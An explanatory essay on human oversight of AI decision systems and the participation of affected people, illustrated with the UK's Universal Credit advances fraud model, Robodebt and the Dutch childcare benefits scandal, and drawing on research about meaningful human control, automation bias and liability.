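# Human oversight of AI systems and the participation of affected people: what is required, and whether it works

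## What is human oversight of AI, and how does it differ from participation?

Human oversight of an AI system means that people assigned by an organisation monitor the system and intervene to reduce the risks of using it. Participation is the influence that affected people have over whether an organisation uses an AI system, how it does so and under what rules. Affected people are those whom the system's outputs are about or have consequences for, and many of them never use the system themselves. Laws and standards increasingly call for both oversight and participation, and Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known oversight clause. The two involve different people and correct different kinds of mistake, though public debate tends to treat them as one thing, keeping humans in charge.

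### One decision about a benefit advance

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover bills until their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the financial year 2024–25. Before DWP pays, a machine-learning model estimates the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from December 2025, describes how the department then handles requests. A request with a high score goes to an employee, who examines the available information and approves or declines it. The employee sees no score and does not know that a model sent the case. DWP also mixes in control cases, so employees cannot conclude anything about a claimant from the referral alone. Requests that no fraud control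 flags go through automatically.

In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a written answer from October, the department denied using AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The word "directly" matters because the model's score still determines whose request an official examines before any money is paid.

Several people could supervise this system. The employee can approve a request that the model marked as risky. DWP's analysts can compare a year of flags with a year of outcomes and have the model retrained, managers can switch it off, and an outside regulator can require DWP to explain it. The system affects more people than the applicants who are refused. In a letter to MPs, DWP said its staff had refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years, directly saving less than £5 million. Applicants whom the model flagged and an employee then approved typically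 got their money a day later than others. The model also scores the applicants it never flags, who make almost a million advance claims a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*.

Other schemes also use a model to choose cases for staff to review. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November 2026 DWP was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for wider review, and that it had promised staff would make all decisions. New Zealand's public accident insurer trained a model to find claims it could suspend quickly. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) reported that staff had reviewed 2,117 flagged claims since June and that suspensions had risen sharply. So the choice of whom to scrutinise can affect who loses money,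 even where officials review every flagged case.

### In the loop, on the loop and on request

With a human in the loop, no output takes effect until a person has acted on it. For example, an employee must approve or decline a flagged advance. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as when a safety operator monitors a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard.

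Human review on request begins after a decision, when a person affected by it asks for someone to look at it again. An applicant who is refused an advance can appeal in the ordinary way, and DWP has no separate route for cases that the model flagged. This kind of review can catch only mistakes that harm someone who notices and complains. It misses cases where the department pays an applicant in error, because that applicant will not appeal.

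Researchers use "in the loop" and "on the loop" for very different set-ups. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by whether the process could still produce a decision without the person. If it could not, the person was in the loop, a position they compare to a gate. If it could, but the person was able to prevent or change the decision, the person was on the loop, which they compare to a switch. On an older scale of automation levels, the move from one to the other is just one more increase in machine authority. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. A person who does not respond therefore blocks the suggestion at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

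The test applies to each decision process separately. The same car may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver can still influence the braking by adjusting its sensitivity beforehand, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement. They call involvement synchronous when a person can intervene before a particular output takes effect, and asynchronous when a person reviews the logs afterwards and changes how the system handles later cases.

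Being in the loop does not guarantee that a person exercises judgement. Someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without looking, passes the causal test for being in the loop because no decision would be issued without the click, but the click does not reduce risk. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for a person who is systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor the system consciously and intervene, so that the risks fall substantially. They always class this as a switch role, even when the same person also has the gate role. They consider holding both roles a hazard, because whoever runs a process has less distance from it, and they suggest putting an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

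In the benefits case, DWP calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard", and a careful employee does protect an honest applicant from a bad flag. But an employee who does not know that a model exists can hardly monitor it. By Baum and Laux's definition, someone else in the department has to oversee the model, however careful the employee is.

### The Dagstuhl definition and its layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. The work is often distributed across people and organisations, and it is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. This framework came out of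 a meeting of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German seminar centre for computer science. Baum and Laux both contributed to it.

The word "deliberate" narrows the concept most, because it means an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they are typically experts in the subject, such as doctors, or people trained to detect AI failures. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) lists interventions that range from overwriting a single output to taking manual control or stopping the system and calling in its developers. The clause on effectiveness is hard to apply because it requires some estimate of how much harm would have occurred without oversight.

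Gaube and colleagues illustrate the framework with an AI tool that reads CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage, and radiologists or emergency clinicians decide what to do. A miss can leave a bleed untreated, while a false alarm can lead to a needless intervention. The framework divides the oversight of such a tool into layers:

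- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist notices that the tool has misread one patient's scan, overrides it and corrects the report.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together. A clinical safety officer follows misses and false alarms across patients, and a governance committee may then confine the tool to certain patient groups, or developers may retrain it because its performance has drifted.
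- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on retraining.

Some faults can't be seen in any single case, which is why the radiologist alone would not be enough. The benefits model had such a fault. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment, compared age groups over a full year. Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but employees refused the older group's flagged requests only 0.58 times as often. Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and employees refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate. DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and decided to retrain it.

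The IMA, a British watchdog for the rights of EU citizens, provided a check from outside DWP that was closer to the compliance layer. It took up concerns about discrimination by nationality in the handling of advances and sought assurances from DWP. It recorded the outcome as "no further action" in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

### Catching errors without spoiling good answers

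An overseer can err by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one, where overriding means rejecting or replacing it. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and the false override rate is the share of correct outputs overridden. Suppose a system gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 100 are wrong. An overseer who overrides 80 of the wrong answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones has a detection rate of 80% and a false override rate of 10%. The overseer corrects 80 errors but introduces 90, so the total rises from 100 to 110.

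*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people work with AI, treats this kind of checking as signal detection, a statistical approach to how well someone tells a signal from noise. The two rates combine into a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the overseer in the example, d′ is about 2.1. A more suspicious overseer with the same d′ might catch 95 of the 100 errors, but would also overturn about 285 correct answers. The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they differ in how much evidence they need before they override the AI. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid one missed bleed. A test that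 counts only the errors caught will favour the most suspicious overseer. Overall accuracy can also mislead, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that it can hide a shift in people's thresholds caused by the design of the AI's advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. An overseer with this bias overrides too little, so the detection rate falls. The false override rate may also fall, which can look like good performance. In *Bias in the Loop*, Ugale (2026) gives the example of fraud examiners who over-rely on an AI's risk score, and treats this as a predictable feature of decisions under pressure. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often adopt AI hoping it will outperform human experts, then appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. Withholding the score from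 employees, as DWP does, is a sensible defence against the bias.

However, DWP's published figures cannot be used to calculate either rate for those employees. The department counts a flag as correct when an employee refuses the request, so it judges the model by the employee's decision and does not measure the employee's own mistakes. Measuring those would require cases where the right answer is known independently.

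### What affected people can change

Overseers work while the system is in use, with authority from the organisation that uses it. Participation can begin earlier, before the organisation has decided whether to score claimants at all, and can continue during and after use. It ranges from consultation to a share in the decision. Affected people cannot release a payment themselves, but they may influence the rules under which the overseer works.

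DWP used to pause Universal Credit claims that its AI fraud detector flagged while officials investigated. An employee who checked every paused claim correctly would still have left that rule in place, and claimants would have gone without money during the check. DWP later stopped the routine suspensions. According to the news report *Universal Credit claims no longer paused while AI fraud checks carried out*, the senior civil servant Neil Couling told MPs that the change followed "feedback from claimants and elected representatives". Michael Clarke of the charity Turn2us told Big Issue that it was a positive step, but he still worried about the pressure on claimants to respond quickly to investigators. People had complained and lobbied without a formal scheme for doing so, and DWP kept the power to decide. Their feedback still changed a rule for flagged claimants generally, which an official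 could not have done by overriding the AI in a single case.

Claimants could not have found the age pattern in the advances model from their own cases, because each saw only one delay or refusal. Similarly, a patient with a headache cannot tell that the tool has missed a bleed. Catching such errors requires someone who can see the system's outputs and act before they take effect. Participation is more useful when the system works as its designers intended but the intention itself is the problem, as with a payment rule that causes hardship or a use of personal data that people reject outright. Better error-catching cannot settle these disputes, because they are partly about what should count as an error.

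Review on request falls somewhere between oversight and participation. The claimant starts the review, but an official decides the outcome, and it reopens only one decision. A successful appeal doesn't change the rule behind the decision unless somebody collects the appeals and looks for a pattern.

Xie and Cullen (2025), in *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, define oversight much more broadly, as a capacity that education should spread throughout society. They include participatory design and citizen observatories among the ways of exercising it. They are right that most people encounter AI in ordinary life, far from any designated overseer, but their proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested. Even a claimant with excellent judgement cannot see the model's scores or halt a refusal. And if everyone is an overseer, it is hard to establish who should have stepped in when nobody did.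 Gaube and colleagues avoid this problem by insisting that oversight be explicitly assigned.

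## When is oversight meaningful rather than a formality?

An organisation can appoint an overseer, train her and give her an override button, and still gain no protection from her work. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in September 2026 that having a human in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns organisations not to use a human's presence to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

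Philosophers have studied what else meaningful oversight requires by looking at the whole system of people and machines, while researchers on oversight have looked mainly at the person doing the checking. The two approaches lead to different conclusions in some cases, as a hypothetical example shows.

### A benefits officer with a quota

A benefits agency uses a model to flag claims as probable fraud. An officer sees each flag with a risk score and decides whether to confirm or reject it. Confirming takes one click and stops the claimant's payments. Rejecting lets the payments continue, but it requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Her quota is 60 flags in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and reading a claimant's file properly takes about 20 minutes. Nobody has told her that one flag in five is wrong.

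She can meet the quota by reading 20 files properly and giving the other 40 a minute each. Twelve of the day's 60 flags are wrong, and since she can't tell in advance which ones, she will on average read only four of those 12 files properly. Even if she rejects all four flags, she catches only a third of the errors, and eight people lose their payments by mistake. The agency's records will show a human decision in all 60 cases.

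### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and diplomats used it for the principle that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. Few could say what this required of an engineer or a commander. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control, intended to apply to civilian systems too.

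The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A run of good results does not satisfy the condition, because the system must also be one that would have behaved differently if the reasons or facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but had learned to detect the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

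The "system" here includes the human operators and their interfaces as well as the software. Suppose the agency's model flags two claimants because each received a large bank deposit. One deposit was undeclared wages, and the other was compensation that officers must ignore under the benefit rules. If the officer reads both files, she stops the first claimant's payments and lets the second's continue. If both files are among the 40 that she skims, both claimants lose their money. The legal difference between the deposits then has no effect on the outcome, so tracking fails for those files, partly because of the quota.

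Whether a system tracks human reasons depends heavily on whose reasons count, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open. They allow the reasons to be those of designers, policy-makers and legislators as well as operators, and they accept that a system under meaningful human control may serve bad goals. An agency director who wanted quick suspensions and did not care about mistakes could therefore claim that the system tracked her reasons well.

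*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction that helps with this problem, between proximal reasons, which are close to a single action, and distal ones, such as plans, values and the commitments of a role. A self-driving car may brake, merge and yield correctly and still fail to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Similarly, the officer's process responds to the day's target but not to the purpose of the benefit. Somebody still has to choose between the director's distal reasons and the legislature's. For cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put the traffic rules that society sets through public authorities ahead of a driver's personal reading of them. By the same reasoning, benefit law should come before the director's wishes.

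The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they decided to drink beforehand.

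The officer knows her name is on every suspension, but she does not know how often the model is wrong. Its developers know the error rate but assume an officer checks each flag carefully, so they do not feel responsible for the suspensions. Neither the officer nor the developers meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate what it can do. The agency could close the gap by giving the error figures to a named manager who sets the quota and answers for wrongful suspensions. That manager would not have to review individual cases, because on this account control does not have to be close to the outcome in time or space.

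### What the overseer herself needs

Sarah Sterz and colleagues start from the overseer's job, which they take to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* they argue that a person does this job effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores her interventions by default. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real.
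- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it through. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

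The benefits officer has causal power, since payments continue when she rejects a flag. The paperwork discourages her from rejecting flags, but rejection would stop being a real option only if supervisors routinely refused to sign. Epistemic access is the first condition to fail, because she cannot find out in one minute whether a deposit was wages or compensation. Her intentions come under strain next, because she has to choose between protecting claimants and meeting her target. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may not override a doubtful output if they must then file a report. She probably has enough self-control in the morning, but less as she tires.

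The conditions may also affect one another. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These were the participants' own impressions, but they suggest that an officer whose rejections never seemed to count might also stop trying to understand the cases.

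The Dagstuhl framework from Gaube and colleagues divides "epistemic access" into three preconditions for monitoring: the overseer must have the relevant information in time, detect the signs of trouble in it, and interpret them correctly. The framework adds two preconditions for intervention. The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible given its cost, effort and urgency.

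The claimant's file is on the officer's computer, so the information is available. Detection is the first condition to fail, because she has no time to look. If the bank statements had reached her only after the deadline, availability would have failed before detection. For the 20 files she does read, interpretation may be the weak point, because nobody tells her which of her past suspensions were wrong. She has the authority to reject a flag, but the extra paperwork makes rejection less feasible and probably makes her less willing.

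### What would repair it

To improve the poor detection rate, the agency first has to give the officer enough time to review every file. At 20 minutes a file, 60 flags take 20 hours, so the agency needs nearly three officers for the work it gives to one. It could also have the model flag fewer claims, at the risk of missing more fraud. Training the officer on automation bias or adding an explanation to each flag would not help much while she still lacks the time to open two-thirds of the files.

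Even with enough time, the officer would still face two options that take unequal effort. The agency could ask for the same short written reason whether she confirms or rejects, and drop the supervisor's signature. To help her learn to interpret the files better, it could also send her the results of appeals and of independent checks on a random sample of her decisions, including those that nobody appealed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* links self-control to stimulating work and autonomy, which is a reason to give her some say over the order and pace of her cases. It also suggests that satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though job design cannot rule out ill will.

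If the agency cannot afford three officers, it could change the default so that a flag does not stop a payment until an officer has read the file. Unread flags would then cost the agency money, but honest claimants would still be paid. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly recommend separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, which would keep the cars out of situations they handle badly.

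The repaired case also shows that the accounts can give different results. The Sterz conditions apply to a person, and an officer with enough time, knowledge and goodwill would meet them for each file she reviews. But she would still miss a skew like the age pattern in DWP's advances model, which would count as a failure of the system under the tracking condition. Conversely, the system could satisfy the tracing condition through a well-informed manager even if the officer had no real influence. An agency that claims meaningful oversight should therefore pass both kinds of test.

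### Taking the blame without the control

Suppose one of the eight wrongly suspended claimants is evicted and a newspaper reports it. The agency can truthfully say that a trained officer confirmed the suspension, with the file in front of her and a "reject" button on the screen. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology.

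Elish's oldest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly measured the critical water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Repairs to a clogging pipe had set off the accident, and plant managers had known about the pipe for weeks. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it to "human error".

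In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her correctly, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. According to JOLT Digest, the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, and the driver faced criminal charges.

Elish accepts that the operators in both accidents made mistakes. Her concept does not cover how much blame would have been fair, but the Sterz conditions can help to judge this. Sterz and colleagues hold a person morally responsible under the first three conditions, leaving out fitting intentions. The nuclear operators lacked epistemic access, so they bear little responsibility for misjudging the water level. The safety driver could have watched the road and braked, and nobody made her watch television. But she deserves only part of the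 blame, because hours of passive monitoring wear down anyone's attention, and Uber chose to rely on hers with the automatic brakes off.

Operators do not always take the blame when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press and the lawsuits blamed its manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had been working for months before the story became public. The people most likely to be blamed may therefore be those with a little information and a little power. The benefits officer is one of them, because she could have opened that particular file.

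Experiments suggest that people assign blame in this way even when the facts don't call for it. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, gave about 1,800 participants in four studies a story about a two-member bank lending team that made a harmful mistake, without revealing who was at fault. Participants rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other team member was an AI than when it was a person. They apparently did so because they saw the AI as less autonomous, and they did so even when they imagined themselves as the human. Judging an imagined bank is very different from deciding a real case, but the shift was consistent.

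### Liability and the signature

Courts could correct this tendency or reinforce it. In an article on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that they should correct it; the abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). She holds that where liability depends on fault, a court should ask whether the operator had a material capacity to control the process and used it, neither of which a signature proves. This capacity has four parts: access to relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and effective power to intervene. These overlap heavily with causal power and epistemic access. Silva Urdaneta treats traceability separately, as a source of evidence about control.

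Under her argument, a court would have to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered before moving liability from the officer to the agency or the software company. If the company disclosed the error rate and the agency set the quota anyway, the agency controlled the decisive condition. If the company hid the error rate, it had some of the control.

The claimant must also show that the poor oversight caused the loss. If a careful officer would have made the same mistake, there may be no liability. Silva Urdaneta mentions the doctrine of loss of chance, under which a court can award part of the loss, in proportion to the chance of avoiding it that the fault took away. If a proper reading would catch three in four wrong flags, a claimant who lost €2,000 because nobody read the file would receive about €1,500.

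*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) broadly supports this. It finds that these arrangements often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and it calls on lawmakers to account for differences between set-ups and avoid "scapegoating". Baum and colleagues go further, arguing that whoever sets the rules for an AI agent in advance is morally answerable for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they could have taken precautions. The manager who set the officer's quota is in a comparable position, so on this view she would owe the evicted claimant an explanation even if a court awarded nothing.

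### Are the conditions too vague to enforce?

Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" can be interpreted in many ways. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. An organisation can always explain afterwards why its own arrangement was the best possible. Langer and Baum also helped write the four Sterz conditions, so the warning does not come from opponents of the approach.

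Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as intentional. A factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its output and report problems. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough. That is reasonable for a general theory, but an inspector has to set a threshold.

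The objection is strongest when an inspector has to certify that oversight is good. It is much weaker when she only has to show that oversight is bad. Nobody needs an exact definition of "sufficient knowledge" to see that an officer cannot get it from a 20-minute file in one minute. Many of the conditions leave evidence that an outsider could collect:

| Condition | What an outsider can check | What remains uncertain |
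|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether rejections take effect, and how often supervisors refuse to sign | Whether she would dare to reject a flag in a sensitive case |
| Epistemic access | What the screen shows, when documents arrive and how long files stay open | What she noticed and understood |
| Self-control | Length of shifts, breaks and workload | Her attention at a given moment |
| Fitting intentions | Quotas, bonuses and the paperwork for each option | Her actual motives |
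| Tracking | Whether the outcome changes when one relevant fact in a test case changes | Whose reasons ought to count |
| Tracing | Whether a named person receives the error figures and answers for the results | Whether that person understands them |

The uncertain items are mostly psychological, and researchers have begun to study them by combining several kinds of evidence. For partially automated cars, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares behavioural measurements with drivers' questionnaire answers about their sense of control. Intentions are harder to regulate. Sterz and colleagues found counterparts to the other three conditions in the EU's AI Act, but little about intentions, because the Act regulates what people do. An inspector could still examine incentives, such as the officer's written quota.

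Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Two inspectors could therefore watch the same officer and disagree about which of her decisions were mistakes, and more data about her work would not settle the disagreement.

Some observable evidence of meaningful oversight is easy to fake. If an inspector measures how long each file is open, the officer can leave one file open while she works on another. Results are much harder to fake when the inspector tests the officer on claims whose correct answers only the inspector knows.

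## Why is oversight given priority, and does it deserve it?

An expert group appointed by the European Commission listed seven requirements for AI systems in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). "Human agency and oversight" came first, followed by technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal well-being and accountability. The group called all seven equally important, but lawmakers have since relied heavily on the first. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes many laws that let officials use an algorithm only if a person oversees it. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition in certain cases only if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review".

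Green also noticed that policymakers who call for oversight often invoke human rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that overseers protect them. The argument for giving oversight priority has rested more on principle, and on what happened where human checks were missing or nominal, than on such evidence.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Department of Human Services had for years compared the income benefit recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year, officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. The scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in 2015, replaced most of this work with an online process. According to the official inquiry's overview,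 reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department planned 866,857 interventions for three past financial years and wanted as little staff involvement as possible.

The law based entitlement on what people actually earned in each fortnight, but if a recipient did not explain a discrepancy, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six, and the employer gave the whole year as the period. The system would treat her as earning A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and would demand benefits back.

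The Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people through robodebt, AAP reported. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million paid in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A royal commission concluded that "removing the human element" was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

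Yet putting the officers back would not have been enough. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, and staff too raised debts from the tax data when recipients did not reply. An officer who applied the averaging rule perfectly would still have produced an unlawful debt. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left averaging out and stated falsely that the method of assessing income would not change. The people who saw the fault could not stop the scheme, so the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a clear way for affected people to seek review, publication of the algorithms, and a body with power to audit automated decisions.

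From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and staff individually reviewed those with high scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly. That year the Dutch data protection authority fined the administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. It had used nationality as a risk indicator, and in 2018 it still held the dual nationality of some 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted years before. Officials also reclaimed whole years of benefit over small mistakes, and for a long time the courts let them. A parliamentary inquiry called the outcome an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

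Reviewers who knew the reasons for a score might have caught some bad flags. But they could have done little for a family that had made a small mistake, because officials and judges then read the rules as requiring the family to repay everything.

### Four arguments for a human overseer

In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify three ways human oversight is supposed to make AI fairer: people can correct errors and bias, take responsibility, and bring empathy to a decision. Public demand is a fourth reason for giving oversight priority, and each reason calls for a different kind of overseer.

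The argument from error concerns residual risk, which is what remains after all other safeguards have been applied. Developers cannot test a system on every case it will meet. In an example from Corrêa and colleagues, an AI's analysis of airline passenger records produces only probabilities, so police officers check it before deciding whether to investigate someone. An overseer appointed for this reason has to be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones before harm occurs, and neither rank nor sympathy for the passenger can substitute for that ability.

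The argument from responsibility is that a person must answer for what an AI system does, because the system has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim and is not deterred by the prospect of a lawsuit. That person needs authority over the choices that mattered, such as whether to buy the system and how many cases each reviewer gets. A director who can withdraw the system may therefore fit the role much better than a clerk who can only override its decisions.

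Respect for the person judged is a separate reason for oversight. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a student with poor marks, learns that he is looking after his siblings, and gives him more time. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would have penalised him. Green accepts a version of this argument, that individual justice requires human judgement where a decision depends on ethics and context. The overseer must listen to the person and have the discretion to depart from the rule. An official who caught nearly every error in the data but never spoke to the people affected would not meet this requirement. Discretion also has dangers, and Green cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

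Public demand is another argument for oversight. A majority of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2025 that they wanted more control over the use of AI in their lives, and Green cites studies in which people rated algorithmic decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones. But people who want more control have not necessarily asked for an official to check the AI's outputs, and they might prefer to opt out. The argument also requires an overseer whom the public can see and reach. It is the easiest argument to satisfy with appearances, because an applicant who reads that "a member of staff makes the final decision" can't tell whether that person had one minute or twenty to make it.

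### First on the list, last line of defence

The expert group put oversight first, but the EU's AI Act directs it in particular at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This is sensible engineering, because fixing a faulty model is better than hoping someone notices each fault. But it makes the overseer's job harder, because errors become rarer as the other safeguards improve, and the overseer can then more easily do more harm than good.

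Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, D her detection rate and F her false override rate. Let m be the harm from an error she misses and h the harm from a correct output she overturns. If overriding a wrong output always puts it right, she reduces total harm only when

D × p × m > F × (1 − p) × h

The overseer in the earlier example catches 80% of errors and overrides 10% of correct answers. If only 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong, she corrects eight of them and overrides 99 correct ones. Her work is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than about 12 times as much harm as a needless override. That may well be true of a missed bleed on a brain scan, but it is much less likely when both mistakes cost somebody a similar sum of money.

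This reasoning applies only to the argument that oversight catches errors. Somebody has to answer for a system even if it almost never fails, and a claimant may deserve a hearing even if the system is very accurate. So lawmakers can consistently treat oversight as the last check for mistakes and still require it from the start for the sake of responsibility or respect. They would need to say which purpose they have in mind, because an organisation can hire good error-checkers without giving anyone a hearing.

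### Green's two flaws

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. They were 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on two controversial American uses of risk scores, in criminal justice and child protection. Green found that 20 of the 41 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human input to be "meaningful".

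He first objects that the evidence does not support any of the three. A rule against "solely" automated decisions has no effect in courts or child protection agencies, where a person already decides, and organisations elsewhere can avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. Regulators have tried to close this gap. The UK's data protection regulator, for example, holds that the rule still applies if a person only rubber-stamps the decision. Many of these laws also let people request human review afterwards, but people who have already been harmed must then ask for it, and they may not know they can.

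Green argues that discretion does not work reliably either, because people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London believed matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and detained them instead. In one evaluation Green reports, child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did override many of their tool's errors, but he considers this an exception to a large body of research.

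The documents that call for "meaningful" oversight never define it precisely, but Green finds three common elements: overseers are free to disagree with the algorithm, they understand how it works, and they weigh all the relevant information. Most officials in high-stakes settings are already free to disagree. Explanations intended to help them understand the algorithm can increase their trust in wrong recommendations. Getting them to weigh all the relevant information is hard because automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

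Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight makes bad algorithms easier to adopt and to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that never changes a sentence can't improve sentencing, and so there is no reason to use it. He thinks that if the court doubted the tool's accuracy or fairness, it should have barred judges from using it until the tool improved.

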